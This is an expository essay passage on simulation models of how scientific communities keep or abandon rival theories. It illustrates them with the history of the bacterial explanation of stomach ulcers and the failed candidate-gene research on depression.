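The three-choice field described earlier, where 000 is worth 0.60 and 111 is worth 0.90, shows why. Suppose four researchers start at 000, 100, 001 and 110. If they all see each other's work, the other three copy 000 in the first round. The average is then 0.60 and never rises. The researcher who started at 110 was one step from 111, but moved to 000 because 110 was worth only 0.55.

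If the four work alone and each tries one random change per round, their average after the first round is about 0.58. But the researcher at 110 is certain to find 111 eventually, and the average rises to about 0.76. If they then compare results, all four move to 0.90. They do best by working apart for a while and then sharing what they found.

In a paper on AI advice, Fazelpour and colleagues found the same pattern as Lazer and Friedman when they varied how often researchers copied each other. More copying brought faster early gains but less exploration later. Researchers can keep exploring while staying in contact, though. In *Better than Best*, Jingyi Wu compares groups whose members always copy the best available solution with groups whose members copy a random solution that is better than their own. The second rule can eventually lead to better results because people who copy different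 solutions stay spread out over the landscape.

All of these results depend on the landscape being rugged. A landscape with K = 0 has a single peak, so every group reaches it, and well-connected groups reach it first.

### Choosing between two theories

In the NK model, a researcher sees at once what a position is worth. Real scientists usually have to estimate how good a theory is from noisy results, and they get results only for theories that somebody works on. Statisticians study this difficulty as the *bandit problem*, named after slot machines. A gambler has to play a machine to learn how often it pays out, and every play on the worse machine costs money.

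The philosopher Kevin Zollman applied the bandit problem to science, using a network model from economics. His 2010 version has two theories, each with a fixed success rate that nobody knows. In every round, each scientist picks the theory they currently think is better and applies it 1,000 times. They then update their estimates by Bayes' rule, using their own results and those of their neighbours in the network. If everyone comes to prefer the worse theory, nobody tests the better one any more, so nobody produces the evidence that could correct the mistake.

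A small example shows how sharing can cause this. Suppose everyone knows that the old theory succeeds half the time, but nobody knows that the new one succeeds 55% of the time. Only Ana and Ben are willing to try the new theory. Each starts out estimating its success rate at 60%, as confidently as if they had seen it succeed 6 times in 10. Each then runs ten trials, and Ana gets 3 successes while Ben gets 5.

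If they don't share results, Ana's estimate falls to 9/20, or 0.45, and she returns to the old theory. Ben's estimate is 11/20, or 0.55, so he carries on. If they do share, both add 8 successes in 20 trials to their prior estimates, arrive at 14/30, or about 0.47, and stop. A theory with a true success rate of 55% will produce 8 or fewer successes in 20 trials about 13% of the time.

Firm opinions also make researchers less likely to abandon the new theory. If Ana and Ben had started with the confidence of people who had seen 60 successes in 100 trials, the same shared results would leave them at 68/120, about 0.57, and they would continue testing it. But firm opinions would also make them take longer to give up a theory that is worse. If the new theory's true success rate were 45%, they would need about 20 trials with typical results to give it up if their opinions were weak, and about 200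 if they were firm.

Zollman (2007) found that communities whose members know less about each other's results can be more reliable, but take longer to reach the right conclusion. In the 2010 version of the model, he also gave the scientists firm opinions, as a second way to keep both competing theories under test. Limited communication and firm opinions each helped alone, but together they made the scientists disagree for so long that the community did worse than with either one. Zollman concluded that a community needs *transient diversity*, variety that lasts long enough to test the alternatives and then gives way to agreement.

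*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) varied the model's settings and found that sharing less helps only in a limited range of them. It helps when the problem is hard because the theories are nearly equal, there are few scientists, or each round brings little data. On easier problems, almost every community finds the better theory, and sharing more only gets it there sooner.

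If Ana and Ben each ran 1,000 trials instead of ten, the results for a theory with a true rate of 55% would mislead them into stopping after the first round only two or three times in a million. For a theory with a true rate of 50.1%, this would happen about 44% of the time, but they would lose only one success per thousand trials. In this model, sharing less is most likely to help when choosing the wrong theory matters least, unless two theories with similar results today could later achieve very different things.

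### Followers and mavericks

Scientists usually have more than two options. *Epistemic Landscapes and the Division of Cognitive Labor* (Weisberg and Muldoon, 2009) simulates researchers exploring 10,201 approaches to one topic, arranged on a square grid whose opposite edges join up. The approaches that lead to significant results lie on two smooth hills, and the rest are worth nothing. The researchers start outside the hills and can see only the approaches next to their own.

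Weisberg and Muldoon compared three ways of searching. *Controls* ignore everyone else and keep going in any direction that improves their results. *Followers* look at the eight approaches around their own and move to a better one that somebody has already tried. *Mavericks* move to approaches that nobody has tried, as long as their results aren't getting worse.

Ten mavericks found both peaks in 99% of runs, after 80 rounds on average. Ten controls found both in 95% of runs, but the successful runs took 6,075 rounds on average. Ten followers never found both. Weisberg and Muldoon also measured the share of worthwhile approaches each group visited. A group of 400 mavericks had visited 90% of them after 200 rounds, while 400 followers had visited only 17% after 1,000 rounds.

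Weisberg and Muldoon then added ten mavericks to groups of followers. This raised the share covered from 7% to 15% with 100 followers, and from 17% to 28% with 400. They took this as a sign that mavericks stimulate followers, and recommended a community with a few mavericks and many followers. But ten mavericks alone covered 12% in the same 500 rounds. Adding that to what the followers covered alone gives 19% and 29%, slightly more than the mixed groups covered. These sums count an approach twice if both types visited it. Some overlap is likely, so there could still be a small stimulating effect, but these figures don't establish one.

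The followers' poor results are suspicious too. Weisberg and Muldoon report that followers who started far from the hills circled on their own trails. Under their printed rule, a follower that sees no better approach should move to an untried one. Followers would circle if the program also let them return to visited approaches that were equally worthless. Himmelreich, Alexander and Thompson (2014), in *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor*, identified errors behind the original argument for dividing labour. They also showed that seeking novelty isn't always the best strategy, and their more general model gave them reason to doubt that learning from others helps on complex problems.

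Thoma (2015), in *The epistemic division of labor revisited*, pointed out that Weisberg and Muldoon's results favour a community of only mavericks. Their case for including followers assumes that mavericks cost more, but their simulation contains no costs. Thoma attributed this result to implausible modelling choices and built another landscape model, in which a mixture of explorers and people who develop what the explorers find does better than either type alone. The mixture does better only if researchers know enough about work distant from their own and are free enough to move to it. The recommendation to mix the two types may therefore be right, but the support for it comes from Thoma's model rather than the original.

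The landscape is also an odd choice for studying how fields get stuck. Its two hills are smooth and nearly equal in height, so a researcher who climbs the lower one loses very little. Weisberg and Muldoon mainly measure how much of the hills a community covers, which matters for a topic with many useful results to collect but much less for a field that needs one good theory.

### Promotion by people who share a paradigm

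Unlike the simulated researchers described so far, those in *Persistence of false paradigms in low-power sciences* (Akerlof and Michaillat, 2018) are loyal to a paradigm. Their field contains two paradigms, Better and Worse, and nobody knows which is which. Tenured scientists train students, who keep their adviser's paradigm for life. A tenured scientist chosen at random then decides whether each student gets tenure.

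Unbiased evaluators would judge only the quality of the research. They would refuse tenure to Better candidates with probability α and to Worse candidates with the higher probability 1 − β. Akerlof and Michaillat call 1 − β the field's *power*, because it resembles the power of a statistical test, which is the chance of rejecting a false hypothesis. The number ε measures evaluators' bias. Evaluators who hold the Better paradigm refuse Better candidates with probability (1 − ε)α and grant tenure to Worse candidates with probability (1 − ε)β. For evaluators who hold the Worse paradigm, these probabilities are (1 + ε)α and (1 + ε)β.

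Let σ be the share of tenured scientists who hold the Better paradigm, and λ the rate at which each of them trains students. Then σ changes at the rate

dσ/d*t* = λσ(1 − σ)J(σ),

where J is a Better candidate's chance of tenure minus a Worse candidate's:

J(σ) = 1 − (1 + ε)(α + β) + 2ε(α + β)σ.

J rises with σ, so Better candidates do worst when almost every evaluator belongs to the other side. If they have the advantage even then, their paradigm wins from any starting point. This happens when

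1 − β ≥ α + ε/(1 + ε).

If power is below this threshold, the Better paradigm wins only if its initial share is larger than

σ* = ½[1 − (1 − α − β)/((α + β)ε)].

With α = 0.4 and ε = 0.2, the threshold is about 0.57. If one tenured scientist in ten holds the Better paradigm and the power is 0.6, 53.6% of Better candidates get tenure, compared with 46.4% of Worse ones, so the Better paradigm spreads, but slowly. If each tenured scientist trains one student every two years, its share takes about 38 years to reach one half.

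With a power of 0.5, Better candidates still get tenure 53.6% of the time, but Worse candidates now get it 58% of the time, and the Better paradigm dies out. Unbiased evaluators would have promoted 60% of Better candidates and 50% of Worse ones, so the evidence still favoured the Better paradigm, but not by enough to make up for the bias. To survive, the Better paradigm would have needed an initial share of more than 22%.

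Akerlof and Michaillat use this result to argue against the economist Milton Friedman, who had claimed that a lack of experiments slows the removal of false theories but doesn't prevent it. In their model, he is right if evaluators are unbiased. If evaluators are even slightly biased, a field with low enough power can move away from the truth indefinitely. This result still holds if committees make the decisions, and if scientists who hold the Better paradigm are more biased or train more students than their rivals.

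They add four historical cases, in which power was low either because good evidence didn't exist or because promotion didn't depend on it. Radical mastectomy, a very disfiguring operation for breast cancer, is an example of the second kind, because young surgeons advanced by performing it well, whatever the evidence about its benefits. In 1961 the surgeon George Crile published figures from the Cleveland Clinic showing that survival was no better after radical mastectomy than after much smaller operations. In 1968, 86% of surgical treatments for breast cancer in the United States were still radical mastectomies. A randomised trial didn't confirm Crile's finding until 1981.

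The cases illustrate the model but don't test it, since Akerlof and Michaillat chose them because they fit. The model also leaves out people who change their minds. The Better paradigm could recover from a much smaller share than 22% if scientists convert because of evidence, but would be in even more danger if they adopt whatever most of their colleagues believe. The model also keeps power constant, whereas real evidence often accumulates. In their account, the Worse paradigm stops dominating when power rises, as when Galileo's telescope made it hard to keep defending an Earth-centred system.

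### Copying what only looks successful

In *Nothing Deceives Like Success*, Louis and Dubova (2026) studied what happens when researchers use a proxy to choose whom to copy. Their simulated scientists take measurements in a world of three to eight variables, where some regions have regular patterns and the rest is noise. Each scientist's theory is a small neural network that predicts the measurements. Scientists share data and replace parts of their own theory with parts of a colleague's. As a proxy for a theory's quality, they use how well it fits the data they have collected. Louis and Dubova can also compute the target, which is how well the theory describes the whole simulated world.

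In 2,301 runs, theories looked better to the scientists than they really were, even when nobody copied. The gap was larger in more complex simulated worlds. Communities that strongly preferred to copy successful-looking theories had slightly better theories on average by the proxy, and very slightly worse ones by the true measure. The effect on the best and worst theories was much larger. The stronger this preference, the better a community's worst theories were (a correlation of 0.36) and the worse its best theories were (−0.57).

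Part of the explanation, as Lazer and Friedman's simulation suggests, is that scientists who copy the same few colleagues end up with similar theories and stop finding new ones. But the proxy, apparent success, can also mislead them, because a flexible theory can fit the noise in the data it was built on. In the runs with the most flexible theories, scientists who copied colleagues based on apparent success chose no better than at random.

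Whether such copying harms a field depends on what the field needs. A medical specialty whose worst treatments kill people may gain from improving its worst theories, even if it loses some of its best. But having fewer terrible theories doesn't help a field that needs one correct theory of dark matter.

Louis and Dubova also used an optimiser to find the community habits that maximised apparent success. These were strong copying of successful theories and maximum flexibility, and the theories became worse by the true measure, which is Goodhart's law applied to a whole community. The resulting inequality between scientists resembled the inequality in citations that Louis and Dubova measured in 20,000 articles from each of five real fields, from genetics to astrophysics. This match is only weak support for the model, because many processes can make citations unequal, including differences in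 talent and the advantages of being well known.

### Ways to keep alternatives alive

If variety is valuable, a community needs a way to maintain it. In *How Should We Promote Transient Diversity in Science?*, Wu and O'Connor (2022) compared the mechanisms that had worked in simulations, and most of these also do damage.

| What keeps alternatives alive | What it costs |
|---|---|
| Scientists share fewer results | Everyone learns from less data, and learning slows |
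| Scientists stick to their theories despite bad results | The community may never agree, especially if it also shares little |
| Scientists prefer evidence that fits their beliefs | A mild preference helps, but a strong one splits the community into camps |
| Groups of scientists distrust each other | Moderate distrust helps, but strong distrust harms learning |
| Companies keep their results secret | Only the companies' scientists benefit, and the others may settle on a worse theory |
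| Funders pay for some unpromising work | The people who do it are less likely to make a discovery and get credit |

Rosenstock and colleagues had pointed out an especially awkward drawback of sharing less. The strategy helps only on hard problems, where good data are scarce, so a community that adopts it throws away data when it has the least to spare.

Decision theory offers a less wasteful method. A gambler who usually plays the best-looking slot machine, but occasionally tries another, will reliably learn which is best without losing much. A scientific community could imitate this by sharing everything and giving a few laboratories the task of testing unpopular approaches. The community would then keep testing alternatives without needing anyone to be stubborn or ill-informed.

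Wu and O'Connor therefore favour having research funders coordinate this work, requiring companies to share their results, and giving more support to researchers whose work others tend to ignore. They admit that coordination is difficult. Scientists choose their own topics, expensive equipment ties laboratories to what they already do, and funders may not know which unpopular approaches deserve a trial. Lotteries among good proposals could help when experts disagree. In medicine there is also an ethical limit, since doctors shouldn't enrol patients in a trial of a treatment they have good reason to think is worse.

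### What the models support

Experiments with human groups have given mixed results. According to Wu and O'Connor, Maxime Derex and Robert Boyd (2016) had teams of six develop technologies step by step, in a task where neglecting early exploration closed off later possibilities. Teams whose members all saw each other's innovations failed to discover the most advanced technologies, while less connected teams were much more likely to find them. Two other experiments had similar results. But Winter Mason and Duncan Watts (2012) found that poorly connected groups were generally worse at solving problems. These experiments used small groups and artificial tasks, so they can show that the mechanism occurs among people but not how often it determines how a research field turns out.

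In the models, variety helps most on problems that are hard and whose parts depend on each other. An early favourite on such a problem is often not the best option, and a community that agrees on it quickly may never find out. On easy problems, continuing to explore alternatives only delays agreement that would have been right anyway. Variety has to end even on hard problems, because a community that keeps testing every theory never gets the full benefit of the best one. In Akerlof and Michaillat's model, a minority with the better theory may not survive long enough to be useful unless good evidence counts when its members come up for promotion.

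Researchers can't use these simulations to work out how much variety their own field needs, because they rarely know how rugged their landscape is or how close the rival theories are. The simulations can suggest what to look for in a field's history, such as whether anyone was still testing the rejected idea and what brought the others back to it, but they can't show in advance whether a field is stuck.

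## Stomach ulcers: the bacterial explanation dropped and recovered

Zollman illustrated his model with the history of peptic ulcer research, in which he thought one misleading result had spread too widely. A peptic ulcer is an open sore in the lining of the stomach (a gastric ulcer) or of the first part of the small intestine (a duodenal ulcer). Most come from infection with a spiral bacterium, *Helicobacter pylori*, and drugs that kill it can cure them. For most of the twentieth century, doctors blamed acid and treated ulcers by reducing it. According to the usual account, a single 1954 study led researchers to drop the bacterial explanation for thirty years.

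### Acid, bacteria and Palmer's study

Microscopists had found bacteria in stomach ulcers by 1875, but nobody could show that they caused the disease. *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease* (Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann, 2021) describes two early attempts. Turck suspected a common gut bacterium, and Edward Rosenow suspected streptococci, which he thought travelled through the blood from infected teeth and tonsils. Other researchers couldn't reproduce either man's results.

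The acid explanation gained more support. Its slogan, "no acid, no ulcer", dated from 1910, and Lester Dragstedt later showed that strong acid alone could cause ulcers. In 1943 he and a colleague introduced an operation that cut the vagus nerve, which prompts the stomach to make acid. The operation appeared to work, and surgeons relied on it for decades.

In 1954, Eddy Palmer, a prominent American gastroenterologist, published *Investigation of the Gastric Mucosa Spirochetes of the Human*. He used a suction instrument to take pieces of stomach lining from 1,180 people (another count gives 1,140 samples), about a fifth of them healthy and the rest with stomach complaints. He found no spiral bacteria and concluded that those others had reported came from the mouth and multiplied only after death or close to ulcers.

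Palmer must have missed the bacteria in hundreds of samples. The Australian doctor Barry Marshall, interviewed by Walker in *The Discovery of The Bacterium Behind 5% of All Cancers*, cites stored blood from California showing that 50% to 60% of Americans still carried the infection in the 1960s. Šešelja and Straßer, in *Heuristic Reevaluation of the Bacterial Hypothesis of Peptic Ulcer Disease*, trace the error to Palmer's stain. He used haematoxylin and eosin, which shows tissue structure very well but these bacteria poorly. A silver stain makes them obvious. In 1940, two American researchers, Freedberg and Barron, had reported spiral bacteria in up to 37% of surgically removed stomachs and warned that the ordinary stain was unsuitable. Palmer cited their paper but didn't use silver.

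### Why acid treatment looked like success

Acid treatment kept improving. Surgeons refined their operations, and in 1976 a drug company began selling cimetidine, which makes the stomach produce less acid. *Cimetidine treatment of duodenal ulceration* (1978) reports a double-blind trial with 85 patients, in which six weeks of the drug healed 84% of ulcers, compared with 38% on placebo. Science-Based Medicine's *H pylori plausibility and Greek tragedy* puts the usual healing rates at better than 90% with acid treatment and about 30% with placebo.

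Acid drugs did help these patients by healing a painful sore, whereas the HDL drugs described earlier raised a blood marker without helping anyone. Reducing acid worked because acid is part of how ulcers form. Marshall's explanation is that white blood cells loosen the stomach lining as they push through it to attack the bacteria, and acid then burns a hole. Without the acid, the hole can heal even though the infection is still there.

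But the ulcers usually came back when patients stopped the treatment. *From dyspepsia to Helicobacter* (Pollock, 2014) describes cimetidine as a drug that healed ulcers if patients took it continuously. In *Double-blind comparison of cimetidine and placebo in the maintenance of healing* (Bardhan, Saul and colleagues, 1979), four of 29 patients relapsed within six months even while taking it.

Healing after a few weeks was therefore a proxy for the real goal, which was to keep patients well. Better drugs improved short-term healing, but patients still relapsed. Doctors attributed relapse to an "ulcer diathesis", an inborn tendency that no treatment could change, so they didn't count it as evidence against the acid explanation.

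### An observation in Perth

Robin Warren was a pathologist at Royal Perth Hospital in Australia. In *The Discovery and Pathology of H pylori* (Warren, 1999), he recalls noticing a blue line on the surface of an inflamed stomach sample in June 1979. Under higher magnification he thought he could see small bacteria. His colleagues couldn't see them until a silver stain showed vast numbers of them.

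Warren had better material than earlier pathologists. Before the 1970s most of the stomachs he saw had come from surgery or post-mortems, and the surface had often decayed. Doctors could now take small, fresh pieces of lining with flexible endoscopes, which are tubes passed down the throat. Warren found the bacteria in almost half of the samples from the lower part of the stomach, always together with inflammation, or *gastritis*. Most people told him the gastritis had come first. They also asked why nobody had reported the bacteria before, which he found very hard to answer.

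In 1981 Warren met Marshall, who was training in gastroenterology, needed to publish a paper and hadn't liked the project he was offered. The two weren't looking for the cause of ulcers. Marshall told Walker that Warren wanted to understand the inflammation, and asked for samples taken well away from any ulcer so that damage at its edge wouldn't confuse the result.

In 1982 Marshall and Warren studied 100 patients who had come for endoscopy. They found the bacteria in 58 of them, including 18 of the 22 with gastric ulcers and all 13 with duodenal ulcers (*Unidentified curved bacilli in the stomach of patients with gastritis*, 1984). If infection were unrelated to duodenal ulcers, all 13 would have been infected in only about one in 2,000 such studies.

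Growing the bacteria took luck. Laboratory staff threw away the first 34 cultures after two days, as they normally did with other samples. The 35th stayed in the incubator over a five-day Easter holiday, and colonies appeared. After the study, Warren and Marshall discovered that the incubator had been leaking, and the method became reliable once they repaired it.

Marshall and Warren wrote that a study of this kind couldn't prove cause and effect. In *Spiral organisms in endoscopic biopsies of the human stomach* (1984), Rollason, Stone and Rhodes found spiral bacteria in 42% of 310 British samples and a link with gastritis, but no significant link with ulcers. A reader in 1984 could reasonably have accepted that the bacteria existed and still doubted that they caused ulcers.

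*Ulcers and Bacteria II* (Thagard, 1997) describes how Marshall infected himself that year. He first had an endoscopy to confirm that he was free of the bacteria, then swallowed a culture of them. A week later he had headaches, vomiting and putrid breath, and after ten days the bacteria had settled in his stomach. He began taking an antibiotic on the fourteenth day, and his symptoms disappeared within 24 hours. The experiment supported the claim that the bacterium causes gastritis, but it involved only one man, and he never developed an ulcer.

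### A trial that lasted a year

*Prospective double-blind trial of duodenal ulcer relapse after eradication of Campylobacter pylori* (Marshall, Goodwin and colleagues, 1988) provided much better evidence. Its title uses the bacterium's earlier name. The researchers randomly assigned 100 infected patients with duodenal ulcers to eight weeks of cimetidine or of a bismuth compound, which kills the bacteria. Each patient also received either the antibiotic tinidazole or a placebo. Doctors examined the patients two weeks after treatment ended. If a patient's ulcer had healed, they followed that patient for another year.

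| Treatment | Patients | Infection cleared at ten weeks | Ulcer healed at ten weeks | Relapsed within a year | Healed and stayed well |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cimetidine and placebo | 22 | 0 | 13 | 12 | 1 (5%) |
| Cimetidine and tinidazole | 29 | 1 | 22 | 18 | 4 (14%) |
| Bismuth and placebo | 22 | 7 | 15 | 8 | 7 (32%) |
| Bismuth and tinidazole | 27 | 20 | 20 | 5 | 15 (56%) |

After ten weeks, 59% of the patients on cimetidine and placebo had healed ulcers, but a year later only one of the 22 had healed and stayed well. The 59% is lower than other trials of such drugs had found, possibly because those trials examined patients who were still taking the drug. Some of the Perth patients had probably healed by week eight and relapsed by week ten.

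Among patients whose ulcers had healed, 37 of the 44 who were still infected relapsed (84%), compared with 5 of the 24 who were clear of the infection (21%). Although the treatments were assigned at random, patients whose infection cleared might have differed in other ways from those whose infection persisted. Bismuth might also have protected the stomach lining directly. Looking only at the patients given bismuth and a placebo helps to check for this effect, because they all took the same drug. Among those whose ulcers healed, 7 of the 8 who were still infected relapsed, compared with 1 of the 6 who were not.

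Lam questioned whether the trial had excluded bias. Warren and two colleagues replied in 1989 by comparing only patients who had taken bismuth, with or without the antibiotic. After a year, ulcers were still healed in 17 of the 24 patients who were free of infection, compared with only 3 of the 22 who had remained infected.

A trial could easily have missed this, as the second row of the table shows. Tinidazole kills the bacterium in the laboratory, but when patients took it with cimetidine, the standard drug, the bacteria became resistant and only one of 29 patients was cleared of them. Researchers who tested this combination without checking for the bacterium afterwards might have concluded that infection didn't matter.

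Other groups confirmed that clearing the infection prevented relapse. In 1994 an expert panel of the US National Institutes of Health recommended treating ulcers with antibiotics. Marshall received the Lasker award, a leading American medical prize, in 1995, and he and Warren shared the Nobel Prize in 2005.

### Had researchers already given up before 1954?

To test how much Palmer's study mattered, Radomski and colleagues looked at the decade before it. They searched PubMed, a database of medical literature, for English-language articles from 1943 to 1953 on the causes of peptic ulcers. They obtained 162 relevant papers, searched the text for "bacter" and "spiroch" (to catch words such as "bacteria" and "spirochaete") and read every passage that came up. Only four papers mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and three of those just listed them among other factors. The word "acid" appeared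 in 145. The comparison is a little unfair because almost any paper about the stomach will mention acid, but four out of 162 is still very few.

A broader search gave a similar result. Of the 2,579 articles on peptic ulcers from 1943 to 1953, ten matched a search for bacteria, and most of those were about something else, such as infections after an ulcer had burst. From 1954 to 1964, 13 of 3,251 matched. The share was about 0.4% in both periods, so there is no sign of a drop after Palmer.

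Researchers had reasons to lose interest in the bacterial explanation besides the failed replications and the success of surgery. Rosenow's theory had led to a hopeless treatment, removing every possible source of infection from the body. Ulcers also became common among soldiers in the Second World War, which encouraged doctors to blame stress. By 1950 some researchers explained ulcers by a combination of personality, emotional strain and heredity, with acid as an essential ingredient and no mention of bacteria.

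Radomski and colleagues conclude that the case doesn't show harm from a fast flow of information, and they doubt that historians will easily find a better example. They add that when an error circulates widely, more people have a chance to notice it. Their evidence is strong against the claim that Palmer drove researchers out of an active field, but weaker on what happened earlier, because it covers only English-language papers in one database and starts in 1943. News of the failures to confirm Turck's and Rosenow's work might have discouraged people from testing other bacteria, which would be closer to what Zollman had in mind, but nobody has shown that it did. Palmer's study may also have kept people from returning to the idea. Still, by Warren's account, the belief he met in 1979 that nothing grows in a normal stomach was already about a century old.

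### Was the idea still worth testing?

Zollman thought scientists could hardly be blamed for dropping the bacterial explanation after Palmer's result. Šešelja and Straßer disagree. They argue that the idea deserved more work, though they don't claim that the evidence of the 1950s favoured it. Laboratories already used silver stains to find the spiral bacterium that causes syphilis, and Freedberg and Barron's warning was in print. The objection that acid kills bacteria could also be answered, since some kinds tolerate acid better than others. In the late 1950s, researchers in Belgium found that an antibiotic stopped the breakdown of urea in the stomach, a sign that bacteria were responsible for it. Šešelja and Straßer suggest that information had spread too little among researchers, the opposite of Zollman's diagnosis.

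Science-Based Medicine is more doubtful that anyone could have made the discovery much sooner. Doctors needed a safe way to take samples from living patients, which became widely available only in the late 1970s, and bacteriologists had to learn how to culture bacteria that are so hard to grow. They first cultured a related bacterium, from mice, in 1968. Both views can be right, because someone with a silver stain could have shown in 1954 that Palmer was wrong, but without a culture it would have been hard to find out which drugs killed the bacteria.

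### Suppression or delay?

In popular accounts, the medical profession refused to listen. Tanenbaum (2005) writes in *Delayed Gratification* that decades passed before most doctors prescribed antibiotics for ulcers, and Pollock also reports much opposition. Warren and Marshall did meet disbelief. *The Lancet* held up their 1984 paper for months because its editor couldn't find reviewers who believed it, which Warren called "the reward for publishing something which is known to be impossible". The delay ended when Martin Skirrow, a British expert on related bacteria, had his laboratory run its own small study and sent the journal the results. *The Lancet* published the paper unaltered two weeks later.

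Official opinion changed fairly quickly after that. The 1988 trial came four and a half years after the paper, and the American panel made its recommendation a little over five years after the trial. Part of the delay arose because early drug combinations often failed to clear the infection. Ordinary doctors may have changed their prescriptions more slowly than the panel changed its advice. But the delay before 1988 is poor evidence that the idea was suppressed, since no large trial had yet shown that clearing the infection prevented relapse.

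John Lykoudis has a better claim to have been treated unfairly. He was a general practitioner in Greece who began treating ulcers with a mixture of antibiotics in 1958 and eventually claimed to have treated 30,000 patients. An American medical journal rejected his paper in 1966. The next year he asked the Greek health minister for a trial with 100 patients, half on his treatment and half on the usual one. The authorities refused, and in 1968 a disciplinary committee fined him. His evidence was poor, because his surviving notes don't record how each patient fared and he never identified a bacterium. That was a good reason not to approve his medicine, but a much weaker reason to refuse a trial. The trial he proposed was at least as large as the one in Perth that later proved so persuasive.

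Lykoudis had a treatment but had not identified a bacterium. In 1975 two English researchers, Steer and Colin-Jones, reported bacteria in 80% of patients with gastric ulcers, but the organism they grew was probably a contaminant, and their finding led to no treatment. The episode ended after a pathologist from outside gastroenterology noticed the bacteria, he and Marshall found a way to grow them, and a trial measured how many patients were still well a year later. Acid researchers, including Bardhan and colleagues, had also measured relapse, but to compare patients who stayed on an acid drug with those who stopped.

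## Candidate genes: a literature built on significant results

Acid drugs did heal ulcers, even if the ulcers usually came back. But researchers in the genetics of depression spent some twenty years studying effects that probably never existed. They were misled by statistically significant results, a proxy that many other sciences also use.

Twin studies suggest that genetic differences account for about 37% of the variation in liability to depression. In the 1990s researchers couldn't afford to scan the whole genome of thousands of people, so they ran *candidate-gene studies*. They picked a gene that seemed likely to matter, checked which version each participant carried, and compared how often carriers of each version were depressed. The favourite candidate was the gene for the serotonin transporter, a protein that clears the signalling chemical serotonin from the gaps between nerve cells.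 Many antidepressants block this protein. A stretch of DNA that helps control the gene, called 5-HTTLPR, comes in a short and a long version. Both are common, and laboratories could tell them apart fairly easily.

By convention, researchers counted a difference between the groups as a finding if its p-value was below 0.05, meaning that a difference at least that large would turn up less than 5% of the time if the gene had no effect. A p-value below 0.05 doesn't mean that the finding has a 95% chance of being true, or that the effect is large enough to matter.

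### Ten real effects among 10,000

The chance that a significant finding is true also depends on the study's power (its chance of detecting a real effect) and on the share of tested ideas that are right. Suppose researchers test 10,000 possible links between a gene and a trait, and only 10 are real.

| Power | Threshold for p | True findings | False findings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.05 | 2 | about 500 |
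| 80% | 0.05 | 8 | about 500 |
| 80% | 5 × 10⁻⁸ | 8 | 0.0005 |

In the first row, 5% of the 9,990 false ideas pass the test, so more than 99% of the findings are wrong. Repeating each of the 502 studies once at the same size would leave, on average, about 25 false findings and less than half a true one. Larger samples alone don't solve the problem because they don't reduce the number of false findings, as the second row shows. A stricter threshold alone doesn't help either, because a study with 20% power at the 5% threshold has almost no chance of reaching 5 × 10⁻⁸. Researchers would need about 32 times as many participants to get from the first row to the third.

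### The short version and stress

The first studies of 5-HTTLPR and depression looked promising, but attempts to repeat them gave inconsistent results. In 2003 Avshalom Caspi and colleagues suggested that this was because the short version matters only for people under stress. They studied 847 New Zealanders whom researchers had followed since early childhood. Among those who had been through four or more stressful events between the ages of 21 and 26, people with at least one short version were more likely to have recently been depressed (33%) than people with two long versions (17%).

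These percentages correspond to about 30 of 91 people and 5 of 29. If three more of the 29 had been depressed, most of the difference would have disappeared. The main tests for an interaction between gene and stress gave p-values between 0.01 and 0.06, depending on how the researchers measured depression. The idea also fitted experiments on mice and monkeys. Caspi's team warned against speculating about clinical uses until others had replicated the result.

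By July 2018 the paper had more than 8,000 citations. Caspi (2010) called 5-HTTLPR the most investigated genetic variant in psychiatry, psychology and neuroscience. According to *The Genetics of Major Depression*, researchers had tested almost 200 genes by 2013, and few groups agreed with each other.

Most published studies of interactions between genes and environments reported positive results. *Vulnerability or Sensitivity to the Environment?* reviewed 315 papers from 2002 to 2015 and found that 67% to 83% reported significant interactions, depending on the type of environment. About 70% of the studies used samples that also appeared in other reports, so there was less independent evidence than the number of papers suggests. Laramie Duncan and Matthew Keller reviewed 103 studies from the field's first decade, half of which had no more than 345 participants. In these studies, 96% of new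 claims were significant, but only 27% of attempts to replicate them were. The failed replications also had larger samples than the successful ones, whereas if the effects were real, one would expect larger studies to detect them more often.

If the effects weren't real and each team had run a single honest test, only about 5% of the tests should have been significant. But researchers rarely had just one test to run. *I Just Ran a Thousand Analyses* points out that they can often define the gene, the environment and the outcome in several ways. A team that runs 20 independent analyses of a nonexistent effect has a 64% chance of getting at least one p-value below 0.05. Its members may sincerely believe that the analysis with the significant result was the right one.

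Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, didn't settle the matter. *Individual biological sensitivity to environmental influences* describes two early meta-analyses of 5 and 14 studies that found no interaction between 5-HTTLPR and stress. A later one of 81 studies found an interaction, with a p-value below one in a million. But a meta-analysis of published results can't correct for results that nobody published. Suppose 200 teams test a non-existent effect, and only the five that get a significant result in the expected direction publish. Combining their p-values by the method used in the 81-study analysis would also typically give a p-value below one in a million.

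Culverhouse, Saccone and colleagues avoided much of this problem in *Collaborative meta-Analysis finds no evidence of a strong interaction* (2018). They published their plan before the analysis, invited groups with unpublished data to join, and had every group run the same program on its original records. In 31 data sets covering 38,802 people, stress strongly increased the risk of depression, 5-HTTLPR had no effect, and no definition of stress or depression produced a significant interaction. They concluded that any interaction must be modest and limited to particular situations.

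### Eighteen genes in 620,000 people

Supporters of candidate genes explained such failures by arguing that large studies measured depression crudely, ignored people's environments, left out variants like 5-HTTLPR that the usual technology doesn't read, and used significance thresholds so strict that real effects couldn't pass.

Border and colleagues (2019), in *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses*, designed a study to answer all of these objections. They selected the 18 genes studied most often in connection with depression and registered their main analysis plan in advance. Their data came from the UK Biobank, a large health study of British adults, and from an international consortium of psychiatric geneticists. The data covered 621,214 people, in samples of 62,138 to 443,264. The study used eight measures of depression, from current symptoms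 to severe recurrent illness, and five measures of adversity, including childhood abuse and poverty. Where the data lacked variants such as 5-HTTLPR, Border and colleagues inferred them from nearby DNA with an accuracy of about 92% or better.

They set the threshold at 0.05/16, or about 0.003, because 16 of the genes had one variant that most studies had focused on. This threshold was lenient, because it corrected for the number of variants but not for the many ways of testing each one. They ran up to 128 tests of whether a variant affected depression directly. One variant passed, and each copy of it lowered the score for current symptoms by 1.7%. They also ran 512 tests for interactions with adversity, and none passed, although chance alone would produce one or two passes on average. As a group, the 18 genes had no stronger link to depression than other genes. One of them, DRD2, was linked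 to depression in the consortium's data but not in the UK Biobank.

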